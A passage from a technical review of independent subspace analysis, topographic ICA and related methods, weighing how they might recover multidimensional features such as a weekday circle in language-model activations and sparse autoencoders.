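| ISA with 8 subspaces of 8 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| ISA with 16 subspaces of 4 | 1.55 | 1.41 |

Without contrast gain control, ISA did worse the more subspaces it had. Contrary to ISA's assumption, the norms of different subspaces were more dependent on each other than the filters within a subspace were. With 16 subspaces, the dependence (measured as mutual information per dimension) was 0.63 between subspaces and 0.24 within them. With contrast gain control, almost no dependence remained at either level, and all models scored about the same. Plain ICA, which has no subspaces, scored 1.41. Sinz and colleagues conclude that ISA did well in this condition only because contrast gain control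 had already made the data nearly independent.

This is strong evidence that subspaces don't explain the statistics of small patches. The evidence is weaker for large patches, where distant filters share less of their variation. Sinz and colleagues also tested a model that groups filters but lets the groups' norms depend on each other. On 8 × 8 patches, it did only slightly better than a model with a single norm for the whole patch. On 16 × 16 patches, preliminary results without contrast gain control were 1.39 for the grouped model and 1.45 for the single-norm model. Grouping may therefore become useful as patches grow, though this comparison did not include ISA.

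Hyvärinen and colleagues compared the likelihood of ISA for different subspace sizes on patches of 24 × 24 pixels, and found that it was higher for blocks than for single filters and highest for blocks of 32 dimensions. They suspected that dividing each patch by its length had not removed contrast very well, and they warn against taking the result too seriously. As the table above suggests, if some shared variation in contrast remains, a large block can capture more of it than a small one, so the best-fitting size may be larger than the dimension of any feature.

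A shared scale could mislead us about network activations in the same way. If some tokens have longer activation vectors than others for reasons unrelated to any particular feature, even arbitrary directions will have correlated energies. We can check for this by regrouping the learned directions at random and seeing whether the fit gets worse, both before and after dividing each activation by its length. This division is useful for testing the blocks, but it may not be a good way to prepare activations for a dictionary, because it makes the norm of each feature depend on which other features are active.

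### Pooling discards the coordinate

Vision models pool the energies of several filters by adding them up, which gives a response that stays the same when irrelevant details change. This helps a model recognize a cat that has moved slightly to the left. But pooling keeps only the norm of a block and discards its direction. Pooling the weekday block would show that a text mentions a weekday but not which one.

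Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, give an example in which pooling produces perfect invariance. If each block contains the sine and cosine waves of one frequency and orientation, the energies of all blocks together form the image's power spectrum. This spectrum stays the same when the image shifts and the pixels that leave on one side return on the other, so nobody can tell from it where an object is. Lies and colleagues also warn that discarding information can improve a representation by a chosen measure while losing something important. For instance, removing all fine detail from a film makes the representation change more slowly over time.

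The coordinate that pooling discards can be useful even in vision. Adelson and Bergen mention that Watson and Ahumada proposed computing the speed of a moving pattern from the oscillations that pooling removes. The energy alone is also ambiguous, because a faint grating that matches the filters well can produce as much energy as a strong grating that matches them poorly.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe ISA as an invertible transformation that replaces the coordinates in each block with a norm and one or more angles, from which we can recover the whitened data exactly. Under the model, the norm and the angles are independent, and all directions are equally likely. To see what the norms contribute on their own, the researchers generated images using random angles and the norms observed in real patches. The results looked much like images generated with ICA.

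A dictionary for interpreting a network has to keep the whole code. Both uses of a subspace determine from the norm whether a block is active, and they differ only in what happens afterward.

ISA's likelihood depends only on the norms, so structure in the angles doesn't affect it. Two subspaces whose norms have the same distribution contribute equally to the likelihood, even if the codes in one form seven clusters and those in the other are spread evenly around a circle. The clusters would let us recognize the first subspace as a weekday feature, but we would have to look for them after ISA had found the subspace.

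Whitening can also distort the angles within a subspace. Suppose the two axes of the weekday plane are principal components of the activations, and other features make the variance along the first axis four times as large as along the second. Whitening then halves the first coordinate relative to the second, which turns the circle into an ellipse and moves Tuesday from 51 to 68 degrees. We therefore have to reverse the whitening before interpreting distances or angles between days. The dimension reduction that often accompanies whitening can't be reversed. A rare feature adds little variance even if it is strong when present, so PCA could remove it before ISA is run.

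## Arranging components on a map when groups have no sharp borders

ISA assigns every filter to exactly one block, but features often vary gradually. An edge detector for 30 degrees resembles one for 40 degrees, which resembles one for 50 degrees, so any border between blocks separates similar filters. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) replaces the blocks with a map, where each component has a fixed place on a line, ring or grid. Nearby components tend to be active together, and distant ones are independent.

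### The generative model

Let a_i be the coefficient of component i for one data point. The model generates the coefficients in three steps:

1. Draw independent non-negative numbers u_1, …, u_n, one for each place on the map.
2. Combine the numbers near component i to get its scale, σ_i = φ(Σ_k N(i, k) u_k).
3. Draw an independent number e_i with mean zero and variance one, and set a_i = σ_i e_i.

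The data point is the sum of the components' directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. The neighbourhood function N is typically 1 if places i and k are close and 0 otherwise. The function φ is monotonic and never negative.

The coefficients are uncorrelated because the e_i are independent and have mean zero. Their energies a_i² are usually correlated if the components' neighbourhoods share some of the u_k. If they share none, the components are independent.

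For example, suppose eight components are arranged in a ring. Let each u_k be 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, let the e_i be normally distributed, and let σ_i² be the sum of u_k at place i and the two places next to it. Component 1 then depends on u_8, u_1 and u_2, and component 2 on u_1, u_2 and u_3. Each component is active 27% of the time.

| Distance from component 1 | Shared u_k | Chance of being active when component 1 is | Correlation of energies |
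|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 49% | 0.09 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 27% | 0 |

Component 3 depends on both component 1 and component 5, although 1 and 5 are independent of each other. No division of the ring into separate blocks can express this.

### The approximate likelihood

The likelihood contains an integral over all the u_k that has no convenient formula. To approximate it, Hyvärinen and colleagues assume that the e_i are normal and set φ(v) = 1/√v. A large u_k now makes the nearby scales small instead of large, but neighbours still share it. (*Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules* (2021) uses the same construction in a deep network, dividing normal variables by the root of a sum of squares that neighbours partly share.)

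With these choices, the coefficients enter the density only through the local energies Σ_i N(i, k) a_i². The remaining obstacle is a factor √(Σ_k N(i, k) u_k) for each component, which ties the u_k together. Keeping only the term with k = i can only make this factor smaller, since no term is negative, and it splits the integral into separate integrals for each u_k. The result is a lower bound on the likelihood. For whitened data y_t and perpendicular filters w_i of length one, its logarithm is

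Σ_t Σ_k h( Σ_i N(i, k) (y_t · w_i)² )

where the first sum runs over the data points. The function h depends on the distribution of the u_k, but its exact form seems to matter little. On images, −log(1 + u) gave essentially the same results as a smoothed version of ISA's −α√u + β.

If N(i, k) is 1 when i and k are in the same block and 0 otherwise, all b places in a block have the same local energy. The sum is then b times the ISA log-likelihood, so the same filters maximize both. If N(i, k) is 1 only for i = k, the method reduces to ordinary ICA.

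With the square root for h, maximizing the likelihood means minimizing a sum of norms over overlapping neighbourhoods. Suppose two components on the ring have coefficients of 1 and the rest are zero. The sum of norms is 4.83 if the two are adjacent, 5.41 if they are two places apart and 6 if they are further apart. Minimizing the sum therefore places components that are often active together near each other.

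Overlap also means that rotation within a neighbourhood changes the sum. A single active component with a coefficient of 1 contributes 3 to the sum, because it belongs to three neighbourhoods. If we rotate it halfway towards its neighbour, so that both coefficients are 0.71, the sum rises by 14% to 3.41. The same rotation raises the l1 norm by 41% and does not change the norm of a block that contains both components. A neighbourhood is therefore not a subspace in which all bases are equivalent, and a map gives no natural way to divide a code into one norm and one angle.

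### What emerged from photographs

Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki used 50,000 patches of photographs, reduced to 160 dimensions as in the ISA experiment. They arranged the components on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges were joined, so that no component was at a border. The components were striped patches like those from ICA, but neighbours on the grid had similar positions, orientations and frequencies, with very different phases.

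For *Natural Image Statistics*, Hyvärinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger patches. Position and orientation mostly changed smoothly across the map, and the low-frequency filters were grouped in one region. Orientation jumped at some points, which may correspond to pinwheels, places in the visual cortex where cells that prefer different orientations meet. The phases of adjacent filters showed no relationship.

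The two filters of the energy model show why phase can vary so irregularly. They are perpendicular, but their energies are correlated because they respond to the same gratings. The similarity of the filters themselves would give no basis for placing them together on a map. Hyvärinen and Hoyer note that energy correlations can define a map even for perpendicular vectors, which are all equally far apart.

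Because its filters have mixed phases, a neighbourhood's local energy behaves like a complex cell. Hyvärinen and colleagues tested this with 625 components on a 25 × 25 grid and neighbourhoods of 5 × 5. When they varied the phase of a grating-like pattern, a neighbourhood's lowest response was usually at least half its highest, which was not true of single filters. Neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts in position than single filters did, and were about as selective for orientation. Results with 160 components had been unsatisfactory, probably because there were too few for position to change smoothly across the map.

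The model did not fit the photographs perfectly. Energy correlations fell with distance on the map, as expected, but then levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki expected them to reach zero with much larger patches. Differences in contrast could also have helped keep the correlations above zero.

### Choosing the map

The width of the neighbourhoods influences which properties the map shows. With 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, frequency was an important factor in the arrangement. With 5 × 5 neighbourhoods, orientation and position dominated, and the filters became more elongated. When each neighbourhood contained only a component and its four direct neighbours, the map had little order and the result was close to ordinary ICA.

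In a simulation with 20 components on a ring, the algorithm recovered both the components and their order when it used the correct neighbourhoods. When the neighbourhoods were too narrow, the order was correct only in patches. Neighbourhoods somewhat wider than the correct ones unexpectedly improved convergence, so it may be safer to choose a neighbourhood that is slightly too wide.

We can't choose the neighbourhood function by maximizing the approximate likelihood, because the approximation is not a properly normalized probability density. Setting every N(i, k) to zero makes all local energies zero, where h is highest, so the best map would have no neighbourhoods. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes a related model that can learn the pooling weights. Training the filters and pooling weights together proved difficult, perhaps because of many poor local optima, so training began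 with the filters alone. The learned weights then grouped filters of similar position, orientation and frequency without a grid. Hyvärinen's *Publications by topic* lists later methods that also estimate pooling weights or the connections between components from data.

The number of dimensions of the map is another choice. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki chose two because that is easy to visualize, and left open how many would suit natural images. The filters vary in horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and frequency, so a two-dimensional map cannot keep all filters that are similar in these four properties close together. In *Contrastive Topographic Models*, the filters' position changed smoothly within small areas of the map but had little order across the whole map. The thesis suggests that the small size of the model and the joined edges of the grid caused this.

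A map also puts a component next to others even if it is related to none of them. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki recorded magnetic fields around a person's head while the person blinked, moved their eyes and bit their teeth, and arranged 20 components on a ring. Seven signals from biting were next to each other in practically every run, and the signals from the eyes were quite often adjacent. In the run they show, the heartbeat signal was next to the signal from a digital watch lying a metre away, but this pairing did not recur consistently when they changed the starting values. Repeating the training with different starting values is therefore a simple way to check which adjacencies are reliable.

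### Whether a grid suits transformer features

Language models do have some of the dependence that a map needs. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b occur together in clusters that map out interpretable subspaces, especially in small SAEs. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that SAE features also cluster in space far more than they would with random geometry. Neither finding shows that the features fit on a two-dimensional grid.

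The seven weekdays would fit better on a ring than on a square grid. In a toy experiment, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and the latents divided the circle into arcs. If a square grid counts only horizontal and vertical neighbours, every small closed loop on it has an even number of places, so seven latents cannot form one. Counting diagonal neighbours makes a loop of seven possible, but a compact loop puts some non-consecutive days next to each other, and a wider one surrounds other latents, which become neighbours of several weekdays.

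A more basic difficulty arises if each weekday already has its own latent. Suppose 1% of tokens mention a weekday, each day is equally common, and only one of the seven latents is active at a time. The energies of any two of these latents then have a correlation of about −0.001, whether the days are Monday and Tuesday or Monday and Thursday. An objective that rewards joint activity on the same token therefore does not favor placing these latents together, let alone in the right order. By contrast, the energies of two perpendicular coordinates of the weekday plane have a correlation of 0.33. A topographic method could therefore help a dictionary learn the plane, but it would not reassemble the plane from seven latents that are never active together.

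Unlike ICA components, SAE latents are usually non-negative, so two latents that are often active together tend to have correlated values as well as correlated energies. *Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) develops a version of topographic ICA that allows both kinds of correlation between neighbours. This version may be a better starting point for SAE latents.

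### Topographic dictionaries

Like ISA, topographic ICA can't be overcomplete, but a dictionary with a topographic penalty can. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) arranged 400 directions for 144-pixel patches on a 20 × 20 grid and penalized the sum of norms over overlapping neighbourhoods. The resulting maps resembled those from topographic ICA.

*Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, by Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues, used a dictionary of the same size and added an encoder trained to predict, in one pass, the code that the search would find. The model is close to a topographic SAE, although it learned from image patches instead of network activations. It used 6 × 6 neighbourhoods. Its exact settings had little effect on the kind of features it learned, but larger neighbourhoods made the filters within each one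 more similar.

The penalty itself encourages such similarity. On the ring of eight, the penalty for representing a feature of strength 1 with one direction is 3. If the adjacent component has an identical direction and each contributes half, the penalty falls to 2.41. Topographic ICA avoids these copies because its filters are perpendicular, but an overcomplete dictionary can fill a neighbourhood with copies. This would be a new form of splitting, though the copies would at least be adjacent. Separate blocks create the same incentive unless the directions within each block are perpendicular, as in the Grassmannian featurizer.

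It is also unclear whether maps would still form at the size of a modern SAE. *Contrastive Topographic Models* reports no obvious change in the character of its maps with up to 3.1 times as many filters as dimensions, but the ratio in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionaries is 32.

There is little evidence from network activations, and no published SAE appears to arrange its latents on a grid during training. The closest work changes the network instead. *Topoformer* (2025) builds a spatial arrangement into a language model's attention layers by pooling neighbouring units. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) trains small image transformers with a penalty on differences between the weights of adjacent units, then fits ordinary SAEs to the trained models.

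For each of 20 image classes, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units that responded most strongly and replaced their activity with values from an image of that class. Without the penalty, this changed the network's output 1.68 times as much as replacing 16 random units did. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79. But they chose the units by activity, not position, and the chosen units were only 6% closer together on the grid with the strongest penalty than without it. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the map had gathered related units in one place.

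The SAE results are also hard to interpret. The average number of active latents fell from 1,274 to 1,134, but the network's accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 59.6%. Differences in accuracy accounted for much of the variation in active latents. These counts can't come from the top-k SAE that Ranka and colleagues describe, which allows only 32 active latents. Individual units and SAE latents were no more selective for image classes than before.

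A map can also be made after training. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) organizes the latents of an existing SAE into a hierarchical map, which helped identify families of concepts and isolated features in the language model SmolLM2. Such a map does not change the dictionary, so a poor layout can't damage the features, but the map also can't prevent features from splitting. *From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians*, part of a series of forum posts, proposes training SAEs with a graph of related features. The graph could combine a ring for the weekdays with isolated points for unrelated features, but the post only measures similarities between directions and does not test such an SAE.

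## Running ICA first and grouping the components afterwards

ISA and topographic ICA build the grouping into the training objective. A simpler approach is to run ordinary ICA and then group the components that still depend on each other. Cardoso conjectured in the 1990s that if the data are a mixture of independent multidimensional sources, ICA already finds suitable directions, which then only need to be divided into blocks.

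Simulations supported the conjecture before there was a proof. Szabó and colleagues note that programs for estimating the subspaces directly were no more efficient than running ICA and then searching for the best grouping, and sometimes gave worse results. *Group-Structured and Independent Subspace Based Dictionary Learning* (Szabó, 2012) describes the two-step approach as the basis of the best ISA methods of the time, although how far the conjecture holds was still an open question.

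### The separation theorem

Let s_1, …, s_n be the coordinates of all the sources together, and suppose the data mix them through an invertible matrix. Once we whiten both the sources and the data, the mixing matrix is orthogonal. Any set of perpendicular filters then has outputs of the form

c_i = Σ_j M_ij s_j

where the squared weights add up to 1 in every row and every column of M.

Both ICA and ISA can be written as minimising entropy. The entropy H of a continuous variable measures how spread out its distribution is, and for a fixed variance it is highest for the normal distribution. Rotating the data does not change the joint entropy of the outputs, so ISA makes the blocks as independent as possible by minimising the sum of the block entropies, Σ_g H(z_g). ICA minimises the sum of the entropies of the individual outputs, Σ_i H(c_i).

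The separation theorem needs one condition on each source. For all weights w whose squares add up to 1, the coordinates of the source must satisfy

H(Σ w_i s_i) ≥ Σ w_i² H(s_i)

In words, the entropy along any direction inside the source must be at least the weighted average of the entropies along its coordinate axes. If every source meets this condition, the unmixed source coordinates minimise the ICA objective, and the ISA solution is an ICA solution with its components in a suitable order. The proof has three steps:

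1. An output c_i is a sum of parts from different sources. These parts are independent, so the entropy power inequality applies: e^(2H(u+v)) ≥ e^(2H(u)) + e^(2H(v)). It follows that H(c_i) is at least a weighted average of the entropies of the parts, each rescaled so that its squared weights add up to 1.
2. The condition breaks each part down further into coordinates, which gives H(c_i) ≥ Σ_j M_ij² H(s_j).
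3. Adding this up over all outputs, each H(s_j) receives a total weight of 1, because the squared weights in a column add up to 1. The sum of the output entropies is therefore at least Σ_j H(s_j), which is what the unmixed coordinates achieve.

Coordinates of the same source are usually dependent, so the entropy power inequality may fail for them. If the inequality e^(2H(Σ w_i s_i)) ≥ Σ w_i² e^(2H(s_i)) does hold for every weighted sum, the condition follows by taking logarithms.

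The theorem allows the sources to differ in dimension, but it only shows that the source coordinates are among the minima of the ICA objective. There may be other minima that mix sources, and an ICA algorithm may also stop at a local minimum.

### Which sources meet the condition

The clearest case is a spherically symmetric source. Its distribution stays the same under every rotation, so all its projections onto a line have the same entropy and the two sides of the condition are equal. Elliptical sources also qualify, since whitening makes them spherical. In Hyvärinen and Hoyer's ISA model, a block's density depends only on its norm, so the sources always meet the condition.

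For example, if points are uniformly distributed on a circle of radius √2, each coordinate has variance one and entropy ln(π/√2), about 0.80 nats. Every other direction in the plane has the same entropy, so both sides of the condition are 0.80. Mixing coordinates from two independent circles in equal parts raises the entropy to about 1.32, close to the 1.42 of a normal distribution with the same variance. ICA's objective therefore strongly favors keeping the two planes apart, but doesn't favor one basis of a plane over another.

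For two-dimensional sources, a much weaker symmetry is enough. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz prove in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that the theorem applies if the density stays the same under a quarter turn. The direction with the lowest entropy and the direction perpendicular to it then have equal entropy, and together they form the required basis. The paper also lists a criterion by Takano that covers some weakly dependent pairs of variables, and proves a version of the theorem for complex-valued data.

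This rule gives different results for the months and the days of the week in language models. If the twelve months are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular polygon, with the same noise in all directions, a quarter turn leaves their distribution unchanged. A quarter turn changes the same arrangement of seven days, because 7 is not divisible by 4.

With little noise, the weekdays violate the condition. Projecting the heptagon onto a line through its center and one corner gives only four distinct values, because the other six corners coincide in pairs. Projecting it onto the perpendicular line gives seven values and a higher entropy. There are seven low-entropy directions, 25.7 degrees apart. No two are perpendicular, so whichever basis we choose, one of these directions has a lower entropy than the weighted average of the two axes.

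This probably does little harm, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and mixing the weekdays with another independent feature would produce even more distinct values. The heptagon also has the same moments as a uniform circle up to the sixth order, so ICA based on fourth moments cannot distinguish the two. A larger gap is that the weekday feature Engels and colleagues found looked more like a cone in three dimensions, which none of the known cases covers.

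### Grouping by leftover dependence

Finding the right order by trial and error is impossible for all but the smallest problems. There are about 10^181 ways to divide 160 components into 40 blocks of four. If the block sizes are also unknown, the sizes alone can be chosen in about 10^11 ways for 160 dimensions and 10^27 ways for 768, by the formula that Szabó gives. Clustering avoids this search, since 160 components have only 12,720 pairs to compare:

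1. Whiten the data and run ICA.
2. Measure the remaining dependence between every two components.
3. Cluster the components so that dependence is strong within clusters and weak between them.
4. Treat each cluster as a block, whose dimension is the number of components in it.

The last step is how the method handles unknown block sizes, though the result depends on where we set the threshold for strong dependence.

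The ordinary correlation between components is useless for grouping them because whitening has already made it zero. The correlation of energies is quick to compute and works well for rare features such as the weekday plane, where it was 0.33. But if a circular feature is present half the time, this correlation is exactly zero, and if the feature is always present, the correlation is −1, because one energy rises as the other falls. Mutual information, which Szabó recommends, detects the dependence in all three cases but is harder to estimate from a sample.

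Measures that compare two components at a time can also miss a block altogether. Suppose three components each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, and the third is the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, but together they form a single three-dimensional source.

Researchers used the two-step method before ISA had a formal model, to look for the heartbeat of an unborn child in electrical recordings from its mother. They ran ICA and then, as Szabó describes, used expert knowledge to assign the components to different subspaces. A person who knows what a heartbeat looks like can do this grouping by eye, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the components inside a language model.

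### What the data can determine

Even with unlimited data, the order of the subspaces and the basis within each one remain arbitrary. Szabó and colleagues note that any invertible transformation within a subspace is possible before whitening, but only rotations and reflections are possible afterwards.

The subspaces are determined only if they are irreducible, which here means that no choice of basis splits them into independent parts. (Engels and colleagues also exclude mixtures, so their definition is stricter.) If four components are all independent, we can pair them in three ways, and every pairing gives two independent blocks. Fixing b in advance would force us to choose one of these meaningless pairings, whereas clustering by dependence would correctly leave all four components ungrouped.

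Normally distributed parts are an exception. After whitening, any rotation of two independent normal variables gives two new independent normal variables, so the data can determine the subspace that contains all the normal parts, but not how to divide it. In the proof, mixing two such sources leaves the entropy unchanged, so ICA cannot separate them. If at most one dimension is normal and all sources are irreducible, the subspaces are unique apart from their order.

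In a network, a sum of many weak features can look normally distributed even if none of the features is. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and high for a variable that is usually small but occasionally very large. In three language models, it found that activations projected onto random directions were close to normal.

### Clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder

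The usual counterpart to this method for neural networks is to train an SAE and cluster its latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, whereas Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that are often active together. Which approach works depends on how the SAE represents the feature.

Consider a circular feature that is present on 1% of tokens. Since SAE latents are usually non-negative, two latents cannot act as a basis for the whole plane. The closest equivalent is four latents, one for each half of the two axes. Alternatively, the SAE might divide the circle into seven arcs and activate only one latent at a time:

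| How the SAE represents the circle | Cosine between neighbouring directions | Correlation of neighbours' energies |
|---|---|---|
| Four half-axes | 0 | 0.16 |
| Seven separate arcs | 0.62 | About 0 |

Grouping components by joint activity can link the half-axes into one cluster but misses the arcs, while grouping them by similarity of direction links the arcs but misses the half-axes. The theorem only supports grouping basis directions that are dependent, so grouping by similarity needs a separate justification.

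This is also the theorem's least realistic premise for SAEs. ICA has to keep a basis of each subspace because its filters are perpendicular. An SAE has no such constraint, and its training can favour splitting a feature into many directions. If clustering collects all the pieces, a PCA of their combined reconstruction can still recover the plane, as it did for the weekdays. But this depends on the similarity threshold. A threshold that is too high splits the circle across several clusters, and one that is too low adds unrelated features whose directions overlap only because of superposition.

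The theorem also assumes that the mixing matrix is invertible, so there can be no more source coordinates than dimensions. Without this assumption, the proof still gives a lower bound on the sum of the output entropies, with each source coordinate weighted in proportion to its share of the variance. But 768 outputs cannot separate the coordinates of 4,096 six-dimensional features, so no choice of filters reaches the bound, and the best choice may mix many features in each output. An SAE can have enough latents for all the features, but its encoder is nonlinear and its directions are not perpendicular, so the proof does not apply to it.

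Finally, the features have to be independent of each other. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that network activations satisfy either this assumption or invertibility. Suppose weekdays and months each lie on a circle and each appear on 1% of tokens, and half of the tokens with a weekday also have a month. The energies of a weekday coordinate and a month coordinate are then just as strongly correlated as those of two weekday coordinates. This co-occurrence would cause grouping by energy correlation to merge the two features. Grouping by mutual information could still separate them, because on a circle one coordinate determines the other up to its sign.

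### ICA on language model activations

ICA has had a poor reputation among researchers who study language models because early comparisons found that it was no more interpretable than SAEs. Liu and Han argue that part of the problem was a standard program that often fails to converge when run on activations. They used FastICA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all filters to make their outputs less normally distributed. The usual stopping rule accepts the result only when every filter has almost stopped changing.

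With a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, only 2 of 12 layers satisfied this rule. Dividing each activation by its length before whitening raised the number to 8, and also accepting layers in which 95% of the components had settled raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, Liu and Han kept halving the number of components until the algorithm converged. Multidimensional features could be one cause of the slow convergence, although Liu and Han do not test this. If the data are rotationally symmetric within a subspace, all bases for it are equally good, so the filters may keep rotating without improving.

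The resulting components were mostly easy to interpret. Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and confidently labeled 127 of the 150. For each of the 127, a second expert then wrote new prompts that should activate the component and others that should not. The results fully supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other six. Many components responded to particular words or phrases, but others responded to something broader, such as discussion of video games.

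ICA also did about as well as public SAEs when a classifier could use only a few components to recognise a concept. Removing a small or medium number of components affected the intended concept more selectively with ICA than with SAEs, but SAEs caught up as more were removed. The two methods find partly different directions, with the typical ICA component in the samples having a cosine of about 0.43 with the nearest SAE direction. Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with much unused potential.

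These results do not show whether the components are complete features. If ICA placed one axis of the weekday plane through Monday, the strongest examples on its positive side would all mention Monday, and those on its negative side would mention Thursday or Friday. An annotator could confidently label the component "Monday" without noticing that it is only one dimension of a two-dimensional feature.

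Liu and Han analyze only single components, so nobody has yet tried grouping the components they found. This would take little compute, because the 768 components of a layer in GPT-2 Small form fewer than 300,000 pairs. Dividing activations by their length should also help, since it removes differences in overall scale. But ICA returns at most d components, so it could find only a small part of the features that an overcomplete dictionary is meant to capture.

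### Dividing the whole activation space into subspaces

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) searches for subspaces directly but also uses leftover dependence to decide their sizes. Its method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates the activations and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds the nearest neighbour of every activation in a large sample. It then adjusts the rotation to minimize the distances between activations and their nearest neighbours.

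The reasoning starts from variables whose values exclude each other, such as the previous token, which can be "the" or "under" but not both. If all values of one such variable share a subspace, the activations projected onto it lie along a few lines, and close neighbours are easy to find. A subspace that mixes two variables contains many more combinations of values, so its points are further apart.

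Huang and Hahn's method is also closely related to ISA, which minimises the sum of the block entropies. A standard estimate of entropy is the average logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbour, plus a constant, so reducing these distances tends to reduce that sum. The correspondence is only approximate because Huang and Hahn minimise the distances themselves. They left out the logarithm because adding it did not help.

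To find the block sizes, the method starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between every pair. It divides each estimate by the combined dimension of the two blocks, merges the pair if the result exceeds a threshold, and continues training. Clustering after ICA leaves the directions as ICA found them, but this method can correct them after each merge.

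One toy network had 40 features in 12 dimensions, split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network stored the groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the method recovered both subspaces, with six dimensions each. In another network with four groups, the scaled mutual information was about 0.5 between blocks that belonged together and below 0.03 for all other pairs, so the threshold was easy to set. With 160 or 400 features, the results were only close to correct, mainly because the rotation got stuck before reaching the best solution.

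The networks kept the groups' subspaces perpendicular only when the groups were active often enough. The subspaces began to overlap when each group was inactive 75% of the time. Most features of a language model are probably inactive far more often than that, so many of their subspaces should overlap too. No division into perpendicular blocks can separate subspaces that overlap.

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information whose location earlier studies had traced, such as the previous token or the starting year in a sentence about a range of years. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with its contents for a different input and measured the effect on the model's output. A Gini coefficient summarises how concentrated the effect is, with 0 meaning that all blocks matter equally and values near 1 that a single block matters. They calculated it for the raw effects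 and again after dividing each effect by the block's dimension or variance:

| Method | Raw effects | Average of all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Clustered SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two versions | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. Their method clearly beats clustered SAE latents on the overall average, although the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests. The two methods are practically equal on raw effects, so the advantage comes from the corrections for dimension and variance. The table shows their method with its best settings, which probably overstates its performance somewhat.

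Many of the blocks had a consistent meaning. At one layer of GPT-2, separate blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted what it had learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional block mainly affected whether the model used what it had learned, and a 64-dimensional block mainly affected whether it used the statement in the prompt.

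These blocks are much larger than the two-dimensional plane of a weekday feature. In the language models, Huang and Hahn started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, which allows at most 24 blocks in GPT-2 Small. They expect that variables with only a few values occupy much smaller subspaces, which a finer division might find. But even two-dimensional blocks would give only 384 perpendicular subspaces, while a dictionary has thousands of overlapping blocks.

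## Reading a two-dimensional block as amplitude and phase

Polar coordinates are a natural way to read the code of a two-dimensional block, with the code's length as the amplitude and its angle as the phase. ISA learns from the amplitude alone. Complex-valued sparse coding models the phase too, and it also works with overcomplete dictionaries. *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (Cadieu and Olshausen, 2009) developed this method to separate what is in a film from how it moves, and *Learning Intermediate-Level Representations of Form and Motion from Natural Movies* (Cadieu and Olshausen, 2012) extended it.

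### The model

Each unit has a complex basis function, which is an image patch whose pixels are complex numbers. Its real and imaginary parts are two ordinary patches, so they serve as the directions d_g1 and d_g2 of a block with b = 2. The unit's coefficient has an amplitude a_g and a phase φ_g, and both can change from frame to frame. The model of frame t is

x_t = Σ_g a_g(t) [cos φ_g(t) · d_g1 + sin φ_g(t) · d_g2] + ε

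The block's code is therefore z_g = a_g (cos φ_g, sin φ_g), and the complex numbers are only a convenient notation for it.

To find the codes, the model minimises

Σ_t ( ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²/σ² + λ Σ_g a_g(t) + Σ_g (a_g(t) − a_g(t−1))² )

where x̂_t is the reconstruction of the frame and σ² is the noise variance. The term with λ is the mixed norm l2,1, since a_g is the length of the block's code. The last term penalizes amplitudes that change quickly. Nothing in this objective penalizes the phase, so it can turn as fast as the film requires. As Młynarski (2013) notes in *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds*, the model without the last term is the same as ISA with two-dimensional subspaces if there is no noise and the dictionary is not overcomplete.

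Inference adjusts the amplitudes and phases by gradient descent. Let r be the residual, p = cos φ_g · d_g1 + sin φ_g · d_g2 the pattern the block currently adds, and q = −sin φ_g · d_g1 + cos φ_g · d_g2 the pattern it would add a quarter of a cycle later. Training repeats these steps:

1. Increase a_g if the residual resembles p, but subtract a constant for sparsity and pull a_g towards its value in the previous frame.
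2. Turn φ_g in proportion to a_g (r · q), so that the pattern moves towards what the residual still contains.
3. When the codes have settled, add a small multiple of r a_g cos φ_g to d_g1 and of r a_g sin φ_g to d_g2, summed over the frames, and rescale the basis function to length one.

### A moving grating

Suppose a grating of strength 2 repeats every 8 pixels and moves by one pixel per frame. It advances by an eighth of a cycle, or 45 degrees, each time. An ideal block whose directions are perpendicular and a quarter of a cycle apart gives these codes:

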